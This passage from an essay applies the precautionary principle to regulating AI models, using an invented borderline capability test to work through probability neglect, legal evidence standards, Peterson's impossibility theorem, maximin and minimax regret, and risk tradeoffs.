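A trigger also has to work when the people applying it are frightened. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and give too little attention to how likely it is. They then demand regulation, and governments may respond with costly measures against unlikely dangers.

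In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked some people to imagine an experiment with a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to state how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined a chance of a $20 penalty. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, roughly in line with the size of the risk. To avoid the shock, people would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the payment by less than half.

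In a similar experiment, Sunstein asked 83 University of Chicago law students the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. He randomly divided them into four groups, each given a risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000 and either a plain or a gruesome description of the cancer. With the plain description, the tenfold higher risk raised the mean payment by 173%, from $71.25 to $194.44. With the gruesome description, it raised the mean by only 81%, from $132.95 to $241.30, and the median was $100 at both levels of risk.

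The difference between those two increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that emotion made the students less sensitive to probability. It better supports the more general finding that, across both descriptions, the mean payment only slightly more than doubled when the risk rose tenfold.

Other evidence on emotion is mixed. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2001 work, by Klein and colleagues in 2018, and records it as a failure. That attempt repeated a choice between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star, not the experiment with shocks. In the original, with 40 participants, 70% preferred the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting their choice, and 35% when they were certain to get it. In the replication, with more than 7,000 participants, the figures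 were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. However, *Money does not stink* found that people in an experiment with real unpleasant smells and real monetary losses were less sensitive to probability when the smells were at stake.

Sunstein also describes studies in which people received one reassuring and one alarming account of the same danger, one from industry and the other from government. They gave more weight to the alarming account, whichever side it came from. A public that heard 7% from a developer and 41% from a regulator might likewise give more weight to the regulator's figure. Sunstein allows, though, that focusing on the worst case may be sensible where nobody can assign probabilities. He also wants regulators to take some risks more seriously than individuals do. A risk of 1 in 500,000 is hardly worth one person's attention, but if 200 million people face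 it, about 400 of them will come to harm.

A trigger fixed in advance would remove some of the bias. If the rule is to act above a 10% chance, a regulator who dreads biological weapons still has to estimate the chance, and an estimate of 7% would not be enough to act. But a single trigger would also formalize people's tendency to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe". In insurance experiments that Sunstein cites, people treated risks below a certain level as zero and paid far more than the expected loss to cover risks above it. With a trigger of 5%, a regulator would respond to a 7% chance the same way as to a 41% chance, and would do nothing about a 4.9% chance.

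Fear can also affect the assumptions behind the final number. A regulator might assume 5 points of hidden ability out of dread, and a fixed trigger would hide that part of the bias unless the regulator also had to defend the assumptions. Several triggers, each with its own remedy, would handle the sorting problem better than one.

### Evidence that courts and rules accept

European judges have had to distinguish evidence of danger from conjecture. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (case T-13/99), the drug company challenged an EU ban on an antibiotic used in animal feed. Regulators feared that the antibiotic would endanger human health by breeding resistant bacteria. The UN Environment Programme records that the EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims in September 2002.

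The court did not require conclusive proof that the risk was real, but it ruled out a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on "mere conjecture" that nobody had verified scientifically. As Times Higher Education summarised the ruling, risk implies some probability of harm, and an authority may not aim at zero risk. The authority must first obtain a scientific assessment, as thorough as the urgency allows, and then make a political decision about what to do. The court left it to the EU institutions to decide what level of risk was unacceptable and set no numerical threshold.

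By that standard, pointing out that a test can always miss something would not justify holding back the model that solved 66 tasks. AISI's finding that models solved some of its cyber tasks only with a large budget is a better reason, and it might be enough if the regulator's scientists had first examined whether it applied to this model.

In 2017, the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed a precautionary rule for animal sentience (the capacity for feelings such as pain) that specifies beforehand what evidence is needed. The evidence is sufficient once experiments of normal scientific quality have found statistically significant signs of at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species of an order, such as the one that includes crabs and lobsters. Under the rule, lawmakers should then aim to protect the entire order, without waiting for studies of every species.

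An AI regulator could use the same method. It might announce that, for any model, a rise of 5 points when the computing budget grows tenfold is enough evidence of hidden ability. Neither side could then change the requirement after seeing the results. But a threshold this low requires a limit on the number of tests. If evaluators look for 20 independent warning signs, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless model has a 64% chance of showing at least one. Birch's rule also specifies only what evidence is enough to bring an animal under protection, while a developer would also need to know what evidence is enough to clear a model.

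### Does AI meet the trigger in international law?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that reaches beyond the environment. Many leading experts worry that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and the article argues that this level of alarm meets the principle's condition of "threats of serious or irreversible damage". It concludes that states may not use the lack of scientific certainty as a reason to do nothing.

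It is doubtful that alarm about AI amounts to evidence of danger. Human extinction would obviously be "serious" and "irreversible", but those terms from the Rio Declaration set no standard of evidence. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite stricter tests for evidence. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea referred in 2011 to "plausible indications of potential risks", and the EU's Court of Justice referred in 2016 to "serious scientific information" alleging such risks.

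The number of worried experts does not obviously meet either test unless those experts have given reasons that others can examine. In a 2022 survey that the article cites, over a third of AI researchers thought it possible that AI would cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. According to Druzin and colleagues, most experts who warn of an existential threat do not claim that it is highly probable, only that the risk is unclear and so cannot be discounted.

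World Trade Organization rulings allow governments to base health measures on a minority scientific view if it comes from "qualified and respected" sources. But those rulings only permit governments to act, whereas the article argues that they must. The article also acknowledges in its footnotes that the scope of the precautionary principle is disputed. A WTO panel found in 2006 that the principle's status in general international law was still under debate, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that it applied only to the environment.

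Capability tests give stronger evidence of the risk of AI misuse than surveys do. OpenAI's preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model may meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks looks much more like a plausible indication of risk than survey results do. But evidence that AI in general is dangerous is only weak evidence that a particular model is. Even if states have a duty to regulate AI, a regulator still needs some reason to think that the model with 66 successes is dangerous.

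### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers sometimes take precautions because they cannot rule out a danger, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it put stronger safeguards on a new model. This means only that nobody has shown the model to be safe, which is more likely when the test is poor. For example, if a model solves 1 of 5 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its true score runs from about 4% to 62%, so nobody can rule out that it is over 50%. Positive evidence of danger requires a result that evaluators would expect to see more often from a dangerous model than from a harmless one.

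With a flat prior, the 66 successes lower the chance that the model was over the threshold from 50% to 7%, so they are not positive evidence in that sense. The remaining 7% chance meets the trigger of mere possibility, but it meets a minimum-probability trigger only if the minimum is below 7%.

Evaluators' knowledge of under-elicitation adds positive evidence, but about models of this kind rather than this particular model. That evidence is enough to show a realistic possibility of danger. If there is an even chance that under-elicitation hid 5 points, the evidence also meets any minimum probability up to 24%. It might not satisfy a court that wanted a scientific assessment of the particular product.

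Suppose that evaluators rerun the test with ten times the budget and the model solves 12 more tasks, for a total of 78 out of 150. This result is credible scientific evidence about this model. The chance that the model is over the threshold is now about 69%, so the evidence meets even the trigger that requires harm to be likely.

The weaker kind of claim may still affect the public more than it should. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that when outcomes are emotional, people are especially sensitive to the difference between impossible and barely possible, and less sensitive to differences among higher probabilities. If they are right, "we cannot rule out a biological attack" will sound nearly as alarming as a test result that points to one.

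### Caution in the estimate

A regulator can also keep its trigger the same and use a more cautious estimate. In the invented case, it would replace the best estimate, 44%, with the upper end of the 95% interval, 52%. If realistic estimates of the chance of a catastrophe ran from 0.001% to 10%, a cautious planner would use 10%. Using the high end makes sense when a false negative does much more harm than a false positive. It also gives developers a reason to run longer tests to narrow the interval.

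In effect, though, the regulator has chosen a very low minimum probability, because the upper end of the interval is above 50% whenever there is more than about a 2.5% chance that the true score is above 50%. The 2.5% comes from a statistical convention, not from an estimate of the harm that a dangerous model could do. The regulator could also use other conventions. With an upper limit that guards only against underestimating the model, the model fails at the 95% confidence level, where the limit is 51%, and passes at the 90% level, where it is 49%.

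The 52% figure is roughly the highest score that the data do not exclude, but after a few rounds of summarising, readers may mistake it for a score that evaluators measured. They would then be treating a failure to rule out danger as evidence of danger.

The effect grows when a regulator combines precautions, as in the combination that lowered the effective threshold to 32%. The table adds those precautions one at a time for a test of 150 tasks. For a model with one success too many to pass, the last two columns give the chance, assuming a flat prior, that its full ability is at or above 50%.

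| Rule for passing | Most tasks a model may solve | Chance that a model just over this limit is dangerous, if the test hid nothing | The same chance, if the test hid 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50% | 74 | 50% | 89% |
| Upper end of the 95% interval below 50% | 63 | 4% | 29% |
| As above, after adding 5 points for hidden ability | 55 | 0.1% | 3% |
| As above, with the threshold also lowered to 45% | 48 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

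Under the last rule, a model that solved 49 tasks fails. Yet even if the test understated the model's ability by 5 points, the chance that it is over the real threshold is only about one in a thousand. A regulator might want a trigger that low for a catastrophic enough harm, but it should then choose the figure openly and defend it.

A regulator can put all the uncertainty into a single estimate and apply its caution once, when it sets the trigger. If it gives even odds that the model which solved 66 tasks has 5 points of hidden ability, the estimate is 24%. That would count against the developer under a 10% trigger but not under a 30% one. The developer could contest either the trigger or the odds on hidden ability, and would know how much each mattered.

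## Whether the principle forbids every option

According to the paralysis objection, a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because a regulator's own precautions may meet its trigger for precaution, however openly it chose that trigger. Banning a useful model can do harm, and so can safeguards that make the model worse at legitimate work.

### Imagined and documented dangers

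Neil Manson directs his version of the objection at what he calls the catastrophe principle. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that it combines the gravest harm with the lowest threshold for action. The principle requires precautions if an activity could conceivably lead to a catastrophe, even without any evidence that it will.

The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the mere possibility of eternal punishment for unbelief was reason enough to believe in God. Objectors reply that God might instead reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe out of fear. Manson similarly objects that a precaution could also conceivably lead to a catastrophe.

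The catastrophe principle forbids both releasing and banning a model that solved only 5 of the 150 tasks. Releasing it might conceivably help someone start a pandemic, and banning it might conceivably keep someone from finding the vaccine that would stop one.

Raising the trigger to a realistic possibility removes this problem. That trigger excludes both stories about the model with 5 successes, because nobody has evidence for either, but it still covers hidden ability in the model with 66 successes.

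Raising the trigger does not answer Sunstein's objection, because the dangers he has in mind are often well documented. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, calls the strongest forms of the principle incoherent. In his view, regulation, inaction and everything in between create risks, so a principle that forbids serious risks forbids every option. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates the argument with climate change. Failing to cut emissions will probably kill a significant number of people by the end of the century, so the principle requires cuts. But cuts could cause economic changes that leave many people worse off, so the principle also forbids them.

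Medical research raises the same difficulty. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after receiving an experimental antibody called TGN1412. In *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, Martin Peterson (2007) argues that the principle would prohibit most clinical trials, since nobody can foresee every reaction to a new drug without giving it to people. But he reports that independent researchers thought the organisers should have dosed the volunteers one at a time, which would have delayed the trial briefly and added little danger.

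Whether a principle forbids the remedy it prescribes therefore depends a good deal on the remedy. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, making it smaller, and arranging in advance to repair it. Abstaining is usually the remedy most likely to do serious harm itself, because it gives up all the activity's benefits.

In the case of the 44% result, a regulator that clears the model may enable a cyberattack. A ban may prevent hospitals from using the model to find holes in their networks before attackers do. Filters may block a legitimate vaccine researcher. The version of the principle that Sunstein criticizes forbids all three options, because it applies regardless of how likely each harm is or what downsides the precaution has.

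People still tend to think the principle gives clear advice. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice some risks and overlook others, partly through probability neglect and partly because they trust whatever is natural or familiar. On this view, a regulator that thinks the principle clearly favours a ban has probably not examined the risks of the ban.

The objection works against a rule that requires precaution against every possible serious harm, whatever the consequences. It doesn't apply to the weak principle, which never requires precaution, and it barely applies to Sachs's version, which lets a proponent go ahead by showing that benefits exceed costs. But anyone who takes a middle position needs a way to compare the dangers of acting with those of not acting, and Peterson has tried to prove that no such comparison can be both precautionary and rational.

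### Peterson's impossibility theorem

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Peterson showed that four conditions on rational choice cannot all hold. Below, X ≻ Y means the regulator prefers X to Y, X ≽ Y means it finds X at least as good as Y, and X ~ Y means it finds them equally good. L(X) is the likelihood that X leads to a catastrophe. Peterson ranks likelihoods without giving them numbers because defenders of the precautionary principle often apply it where nobody has reliable numbers.

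- **Precaution.** Suppose two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely. If one act is sufficiently more likely to lead to its catastrophe, the regulator should prefer the other. In symbols, if L(Y) is sufficiently greater than L(X), then X ≻ Y.
- **Archimedes.** Better prospects among ordinary outcomes can exactly offset some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe. For an act X, there is an act X′ with L(X′) > L(X) and X′ ~ X.
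- **Dominance.** If X turns out at least as well as Y whatever the state of the world, the regulator should not prefer Y. In symbols, if X(s) ≽ Y(s) for every state s, then it is not the case that Y ≻ X.
- **Total order.** The regulator can compare any two acts, so X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, and its preferences are transitive: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

Peterson meant the Precaution condition to be so weak that no advocate of the principle could reasonably reject it. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, later found a stronger proof that doesn't need Dominance and is easier to follow. As an example, suppose a regulator is choosing among six policies on medical AI, and a difference of 5 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe counts as sufficient.

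| Policy | Chance of a cure for a disease | Chance of no cure | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| X₁ | 25% | 73% | 2% |
| X₂ | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| X₃ | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| X₄ | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| X₅ | 85% | 9% | 6% |

Each policy after X₀ adds 1 point to the chance of a catastrophe and 15 points to the chance of a cure, compared with the policy before it. The Precaution condition does not forbid any single step, because a 1-point difference is too small for it to apply. If the regulator thinks each step worthwhile, then X₁ ≽ X₀, X₂ ≽ X₁, and so on up to X₅ ≽ X₄, so X₅ ≽ X₀ by transitivity. But a catastrophe is 5 points more likely under X₅ than under X₀, so the Precaution condition requires X₀ ≻ X₅, which contradicts X₅ ≽ X₀.

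The argument against the principle depends mostly on the Archimedes condition, since without it the regulator need not accept even the first step. The steps must also be large enough to add up to the full increase. If each step were half the previous one, starting from 1 point, the total would never reach 5 points.

Peterson thinks the other three conditions are fundamental to rationality, so he gives up precaution as a rule for decisions. He would keep it only as a rule about beliefs, under which people who assess risks should try harder to avoid false negatives than false positives.

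A regulator could have the same problem if it compared each new AI model only with the last one it approved. Each model might be slightly more dangerous than its predecessor but much more useful. After enough approvals, the latest model could be far more dangerous than the first, even though no single comparison called for precaution. A fixed capability threshold helps prevent this because every model has to meet the same standard.

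### Objections to the theorem

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts that Peterson's proof is valid but rejects its premises. One objection is that the theorem applies only when the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes, while many writers think precaution matters most when nobody can. Boyer-Kassem's examples of such cases, taken from Stirling and Gee, include the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer and the link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease.

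Stefánsson concedes that the theorem does not cover such surprises. He replies that nobody had yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule for them, precautionary or otherwise. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) now offers one. Let μ be the weight that a decision-maker gives to the possibility of something unforeseen, d the least advantage that the safe option would then have, and g the advantage of the risky option in all the foreseen cases, suitably weighted. Under one of the rules in the paper, the decision-maker should choose the safe option if

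μ × d > g

For example, if μ = 0.05, d = 100 and g = 3, the safe option is better because μd = 5 exceeds g. But this comparison requires choosing μ and d for events that nobody has thought of.

The complaint about unknown outcomes matters less for borderline test results, since a capability threshold already names the harm.

Boyer-Kassem's more serious objection is to the Archimedes condition. He argues that people call an outcome catastrophic because it is so bad that even large ordinary benefits cannot make up for it. Anyone who accepts the Precaution condition for that reason has already rejected Archimedes, so the conflict between the two is unsurprising. He also doubts that all outcomes are comparable in value. For example, it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against the loss of lives in another.

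Taken literally, this means that no benefit could justify any non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe. Stefánsson finds that view too implausible to need much discussion. He observes that most people support AI research because it promises safer roads and better medical diagnoses, even though it plausibly makes a catastrophe more likely. Many defenders of precaution also reject such absolutism.

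Steel objects more narrowly to the word "exactly". Suppose a regulator can rank outcomes only as excellent, good, poor or catastrophic, and evidence only as strong, some, minimal or none. Nobody could then say how much more evidence of an excellent outcome would exactly offset a little more evidence of a catastrophe. Stefánsson's proof avoids this objection because it requires only that the benefits sometimes equal or outweigh the danger. For example, someone who cannot say exactly how much pleasure is worth a given loss of freedom may still be sure that a life with a great deal of pleasure and little freedom is better than one with very little of either.

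The last complaint is that the Precaution condition, as Peterson formally states it, compares only the most likely catastrophic scenario for each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leak at a nuclear power station. With invented numbers, repair method Y kills the repair team in one scenario, which has a 20% chance, and method X kills them in five others, each with an 8% chance. The condition compares 20% with 8% and favours X, although X has a 40% chance of killing the team. Describing the five scenarios as one would make the condition favour Y.

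Stefánsson replies that scenarios with identical outcomes should count as one, and that the condition is meant only for acts with a single possible catastrophe each. This is a good but limited reply. A general principle that leads to a contradiction in simple cases has a problem even if it works better in complicated ones.

Given the theorem, a defender of precaution must refuse even small trades, give up transitivity, or find a version of the principle that does not depend on differences between acts. On balance, this does not show that precaution is irrational. Steel takes Stefánsson's results in roughly this way, as a guide to which ordinary principles of decision theory he must reject.

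### Deep uncertainty and incommensurable values

Two goods are incommensurable if they have no common measure of value. If lives and money were incommensurable, a regulator might be unable to rank two policies or judge them equally good. It might also be unable to say which of two catastrophes was more likely. Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend Peterson's theorem to such cases.

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024), the philosopher Rush Stewart assumes only that the regulator finds at least one option acceptable in any set, not that it can rank its options. He also allows that some likelihoods may be impossible to compare. (He is not the legal scholar Richard Stewart.)

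One of Rush Stewart's two theorems concerns a rule that counts all catastrophes alike. Suppose catastrophe p kills a million people and q kills ten million. Option X has a 2% chance of p and a 1% chance of q. Option Y has a 1% chance of p and a 2% chance of q. Both have a 3% chance of some catastrophe, so under this rule both are acceptable. But if making a worse outcome less likely always improves an option, only X is acceptable. A defender can avoid this conflict by dropping the part of the rule about equal chances, and Stewart concedes that some would.

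The other theorem needs only two assumptions:

- If Y is sufficiently more likely than X to lead to a catastrophe, Y is not acceptable when X is available.
- There is at least one pair of options for which Y is sufficiently more likely than X to lead to a catastrophe and yet acceptable.

Under his restrictions on both, these contradict each other directly. The theorem shows that incommensurability alone is not enough to defend the principle, because an option can be acceptable without being comparable to the alternative. But it gives committed defenders of the principle little reason to abandon it, because they will deny the second assumption. Stefánsson's chain is harder to dismiss because it starts from small trades that most people would accept.

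Stefánsson also considers a version with a fixed limit on the likelihood of a catastrophe. If two acts risk equally bad catastrophes, and only one act's likelihood is above the limit, the regulator should prefer the act below it. This version is compatible with transitivity. However, if it also allows some trade-offs away from the limit, it can lead the regulator to approve each of several chemicals individually but reject them as a group, even when the chemicals do not interact.

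The same could happen with AI models. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a catastrophe, and ten models each have an independent chance of 0.5%. All ten pass, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 4.9%. This is more a practical difficulty than a logical contradiction. A regulator that wants to limit the total risk has to consider all the models together, including those nobody has built yet.

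### Choosing the best worst case

Some writers identify precaution with maximin, an established decision rule under which a regulator chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. On this reading, the principle cannot forbid every option, because at least one option always meets this standard.

The values in the next table are invented, with a catastrophe set at −100. They are based on the assumption that safeguards would prevent most of the damage if the model were over the threshold.

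| Decision on the model | Value if it is below the threshold | Value if it is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Clear it | 0 | −100 |
| Release it with safeguards | −1 | −15 |
| Ban it | −10 | −10 |

The options' worst outcomes are −100, −15 and −10, so under maximin the regulator must ban the model. Maximin does not use probabilities, so this holds whether the chance that the model is over the threshold is 41%, 7% or one in a billion.

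Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, identifies four limits on maximin as a precautionary principle:

- Precaution has to be symmetrical, so the worst outcome of the precaution counts as well.
- The outcomes must be comparable in value, or nobody can say which is worst.
- The result depends on which outcomes count as possible. Far-fetched ones have to go, but it is difficult to find a principled place to draw the line.
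- The result depends on how people frame the decision, and caution in each small decision may add up to a lack of caution overall.

Anyone who answers Peterson by saying that values are incommensurable may be unable to use maximin, because maximin requires outcomes to be comparable. The problem with framing resembles the one with the ten AI models, each of which was safe enough on its own.

Hansson also gives an example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of how hard it can be to tell which option is the cautious one. A lake seems to be dying, and the authorities can add iron acetate to it or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others that the lake will recover either way, and others that it will die either way. The treatment does some harm to land animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake is worth −12 and the harm to the animals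 −5, the worst outcome of treating the lake is −17 and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing.

Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret, which compares each outcome with the best that another choice would have achieved in the same circumstances. If the authorities treat the lake, their greatest possible regret is 5, because the treatment may be pointless. If they do nothing, it is 7, because the treatment might have saved the lake. Minimax regret therefore favours treatment. Hansson thinks precaution is about avoiding the worst outcomes, and he defends maximin as the better interpretation of it.

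The two rules also lead to different choices about the AI model. The greatest possible regret is 90 for clearing it, 10 for banning it, and 5 for releasing it with safeguards. A regulator that adopts minimax regret will choose safeguards, while one that adopts maximin will choose the ban, and both could reasonably call themselves precautionary.

### Gardiner's core principle

Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), keeps maximin but limits the cases in which people may use it. He takes most of his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, maximin is reasonable when:

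1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Maximin seems absurd mainly in cases that fail one or more of Gardiner's conditions. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, another yields 15 or 5, and the better result is 99% likely for both. Maximin favours the first option because its worst result is 6 rather than 5. But the probabilities are known, the extra gain is large, and a result of 5 may be acceptable, so Gardiner's principle does not apply.

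Buying home insurance is one of Gardiner's examples of a case that meets his conditions. Most people cannot predict a fire, would hardly miss the premium, and could not bear to lose the house. He thinks disputes about climate change are mostly about whether the conditions hold, such as which outcomes are unacceptable. His principle also avoids Manson's objection, because an imagined catastrophe fails the fourth condition whether it comes from the activity or from the precaution.

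The next table applies the conditions to the model that solved 66 of 150 tasks.

| Condition | Ban | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods are unknown or very insecure | Largely met. Evaluators can calculate the sampling error, but hidden ability and the chance of a catastrophe are much less certain. | Also largely met. It is uncertain how often the safeguards would fail. |
| Little is lost by caution | Hard to meet if the model would be useful | Usually met, if the safeguards rarely block legitimate work |
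| Rejected options have unacceptable outcomes | Met for release without safeguards. Release with good safeguards may be acceptable. | Met for release without safeguards |
| Outcomes are realistic | Met, as long as there is evidence that tests of this kind miss some ability | Met on the same evidence |

The second condition most clearly separates safeguards from a ban. With safeguards, users keep nearly everything the model can do and lose only the answers that the filters block by mistake. A regulator can credibly claim to care relatively little about those answers. A ban deprives all users of everything the model would have done for them, and in the invented figures it costs ten times as much as safeguards if the model is harmless.

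A regulator could defend a ban by arguing that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. Jonathan Aldred interprets the second condition along these lines. The argument is plausible when the gain is convenience or profit. But if the model would speed up the search for medical treatments, the gain, like the harm, consists of human lives, and the regulator can't treat it as a lesser kind of value.

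How much a regulator gives up also depends on how long it waits. It may care little about two weeks without the model but a great deal about two years. The second condition can therefore hold when a delay begins and fail later, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger. So Gardiner's principle limits, to some extent, how long a regulator can keep asking for evidence, but it does not specify that limit.

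The −15 for safeguards in the earlier table is correct only if they make a catastrophe less damaging. If they only make it less likely, the worst outcome is still about −100. Maximin then gives the regulator no reason to prefer release with filters to release without them, even if the filters stop 99% of dangerous requests.

Few filters, even well-tested ones, are good enough for a regulator to dismiss their failure as unrealistic. A ban on release has a milder form of the same problem, because someone could steal the model's weights. Gardiner's principle is therefore clearest when a remedy guarantees a tolerable outcome while sacrificing little, and neither of these remedies quite does that.

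The first condition is also open to question. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons to give extra attention to the worst case. Some people reason pessimistically because they cannot assign precise probabilities, while others give bad outcomes more weight even when they know the probabilities. According to Rush Stewart, Buchak argues that the second attitude is the better foundation for precaution. If so, a regulator could be cautious about a well-measured 7% chance of a bad outcome, and better measurement would not by itself require it to stop being cautious.

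### Combining caution with expected value

Rush Stewart considers a rule that uses expected value first and caution second. The regulator starts with the range of probabilities it considers reasonable and keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one of them. If more than one option remains, it chooses the one whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

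For the borderline model, suppose the reasonable range runs from 7% to 41%. With the values in the earlier table, the expected values are:

| Decision on the model | At a 7% chance of danger | At a 41% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Clear it | −7 | −41 |
| Release it with safeguards | −2.0 | −6.7 |
| Ban it | −10 | −10 |

Safeguards are best throughout the range, so the regulator chooses them and doesn't need the second step. If the safeguards were poorer, leaving a loss of 40 instead of 15 if the model was dangerous, their expected value would be about −4 at a 7% chance of danger and −17 at 41%. The ban would then be best at the upper end of the range, so both options would go through to the second step. The regulator would then choose the ban, because its lowest expected value is −10 and the safeguards' is −17.

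This rule never forbids every option, and it does not treat a one-in-a-billion danger like a 41% danger. Its weakness is that a regulator can change the result by widening the range. Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, so the regulator first avoids catastrophe and then maximises expected value. That seems closer to the spirit of a strong precautionary principle, but even a small reduction in the danger could then outweigh any ordinary benefit.

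### Steel's consistency test

Steel tests whether a principle's harm condition, trigger and remedy fit together, which requires neither maximin nor expected values. The first test is for consistency, which means that the principle must not forbid the remedy it recommends. To check this, the regulator treats the remedy as if it were the dangerous activity and considers whether it meets the same harm condition and trigger. If it does, the regulator must adjust one of the three parts. The second test is for efficiency, which means that the regulator should choose the remedy with the least harmful side effects among those that pass the first test.

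One formulation in Steel's book, which Boyer-Kassem quotes, requires people to phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it could lead to a catastrophe. In the climate example, unchecked emissions meet that condition, but emissions cuts that slow economic growth somewhat do not, because slower growth is bad but not catastrophic. The formulation therefore requires the cuts without also forbidding them. It would, however, forbid cuts so severe that they could plausibly lead to mass starvation.

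Manson's catastrophe principle fails the test because the mere possibility of catastrophe counts against every remedy. The version Sunstein attacks also fails, because nearly every remedy could do some serious harm. In both cases, the failure is a reason to adjust the principle rather than give up on precaution.

For the model with 66 successes, a rule that bans whatever could conceivably do serious harm is inconsistent, because banning the model could also conceivably do serious harm. Suppose the regulator instead rules out only options that have a realistic possibility of causing a catastrophe. Safeguards then pass easily, since a filter could not realistically cause one. A ban on the model may pass too, but it could fail if there is good evidence that attackers will soon have a similar model and that hospitals and power companies need this one to defend themselves.

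The consistency test also limits how low the trigger can be. Suppose a regulator bans any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. To be consistent, it must believe that the ban itself has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a comparable catastrophe. Few people could defend such a precise claim. If the trigger were 1%, the regulator would only have to believe that the ban's risk is below 1%, which is much easier to defend. A drastic remedy will therefore usually need a higher trigger than a mild one.

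Two more weeks of testing would easily pass the consistency test. But an endless series of tests has much the same effect as a ban, and the regulator should have to justify it as a ban. Otherwise the regulator could use repeated testing to impose a ban that it could not order outright.

The efficiency test makes sense only for comparing remedies that provide the protection the regulator is aiming for. Otherwise, the regulator would nearly always have to choose a warning label. If safeguards and a ban both provide enough protection, the regulator should choose the safeguards. If only the ban does, neither test prevents the regulator from imposing it, however much it costs, unless the cost is itself catastrophic.

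## What the precaution costs and what new risks it creates

Steel's efficiency test selects the least harmful remedy among those that protect enough, but it doesn't determine whether the protection is worth the harm it does. To decide that, a regulator has to count all the remedy's effects, including those on people who were never in danger from the model.

### Trading one risk for another

A measure meant to reduce one risk may raise another. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener call the first the target risk and the second the countervailing risk. For an AI regulator, the target risk might be the chance that criminals use a model to attack hospitals. Graham and Wiener distinguish four kinds of tradeoff, depending on whether the two risks are of the same type and whether the same people bear them.

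| | The same people bear the new risk | Other people bear the new risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of risk | Risk offset. A ban keeps criminals from using the model against hospitals, but the hospitals cannot use it to find the holes in their own networks. | Risk transfer. Vetted companies secure their networks with the model, and attackers turn to companies that have no access to it. |
| Different type of risk | Risk substitution. Filters protect the public from a biological attack but slow down work on a treatment for a common disease. | Risk transformation. A delay protects one country's banks from cyberattacks, while patients abroad wait longer for a drug. |

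Graham and Wiener wanted regulators to look for "risk-superior" moves, which reduce both the original risk and the risk created by the precaution. Restricting access to a model can come close to that. If hospital security staff can use the model and the public cannot, defenders gain an advantage over attackers, although hospitals too small to get through the vetting may be worse off.

One well-documented tradeoff involves RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which is a common cause of severe diarrhoea in small children. The vaccine went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999 the authorities had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel, in vaccinated infants. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to stop giving the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. The CDC later estimated that RotaShield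 caused one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

For American children this was a defensible trade, because rotavirus killed only a few dozen of them a year. The balance was very different in poorer countries. Umesh Parashar and colleagues estimated in 2003 that rotavirus killed about 440,000 children under five each year worldwide, or about 34 in every 10,000 children. If RotaShield had prevented only half of those deaths, it would have saved 17 lives per 10,000 children, compared with one or two cases of blocked bowel. But poorer countries did not take up a vaccine that the United States had dropped. American children got the next rotavirus vaccine in 2006, after its manufacturer tested it on more than 60,000 infants to rule out the same side effect.

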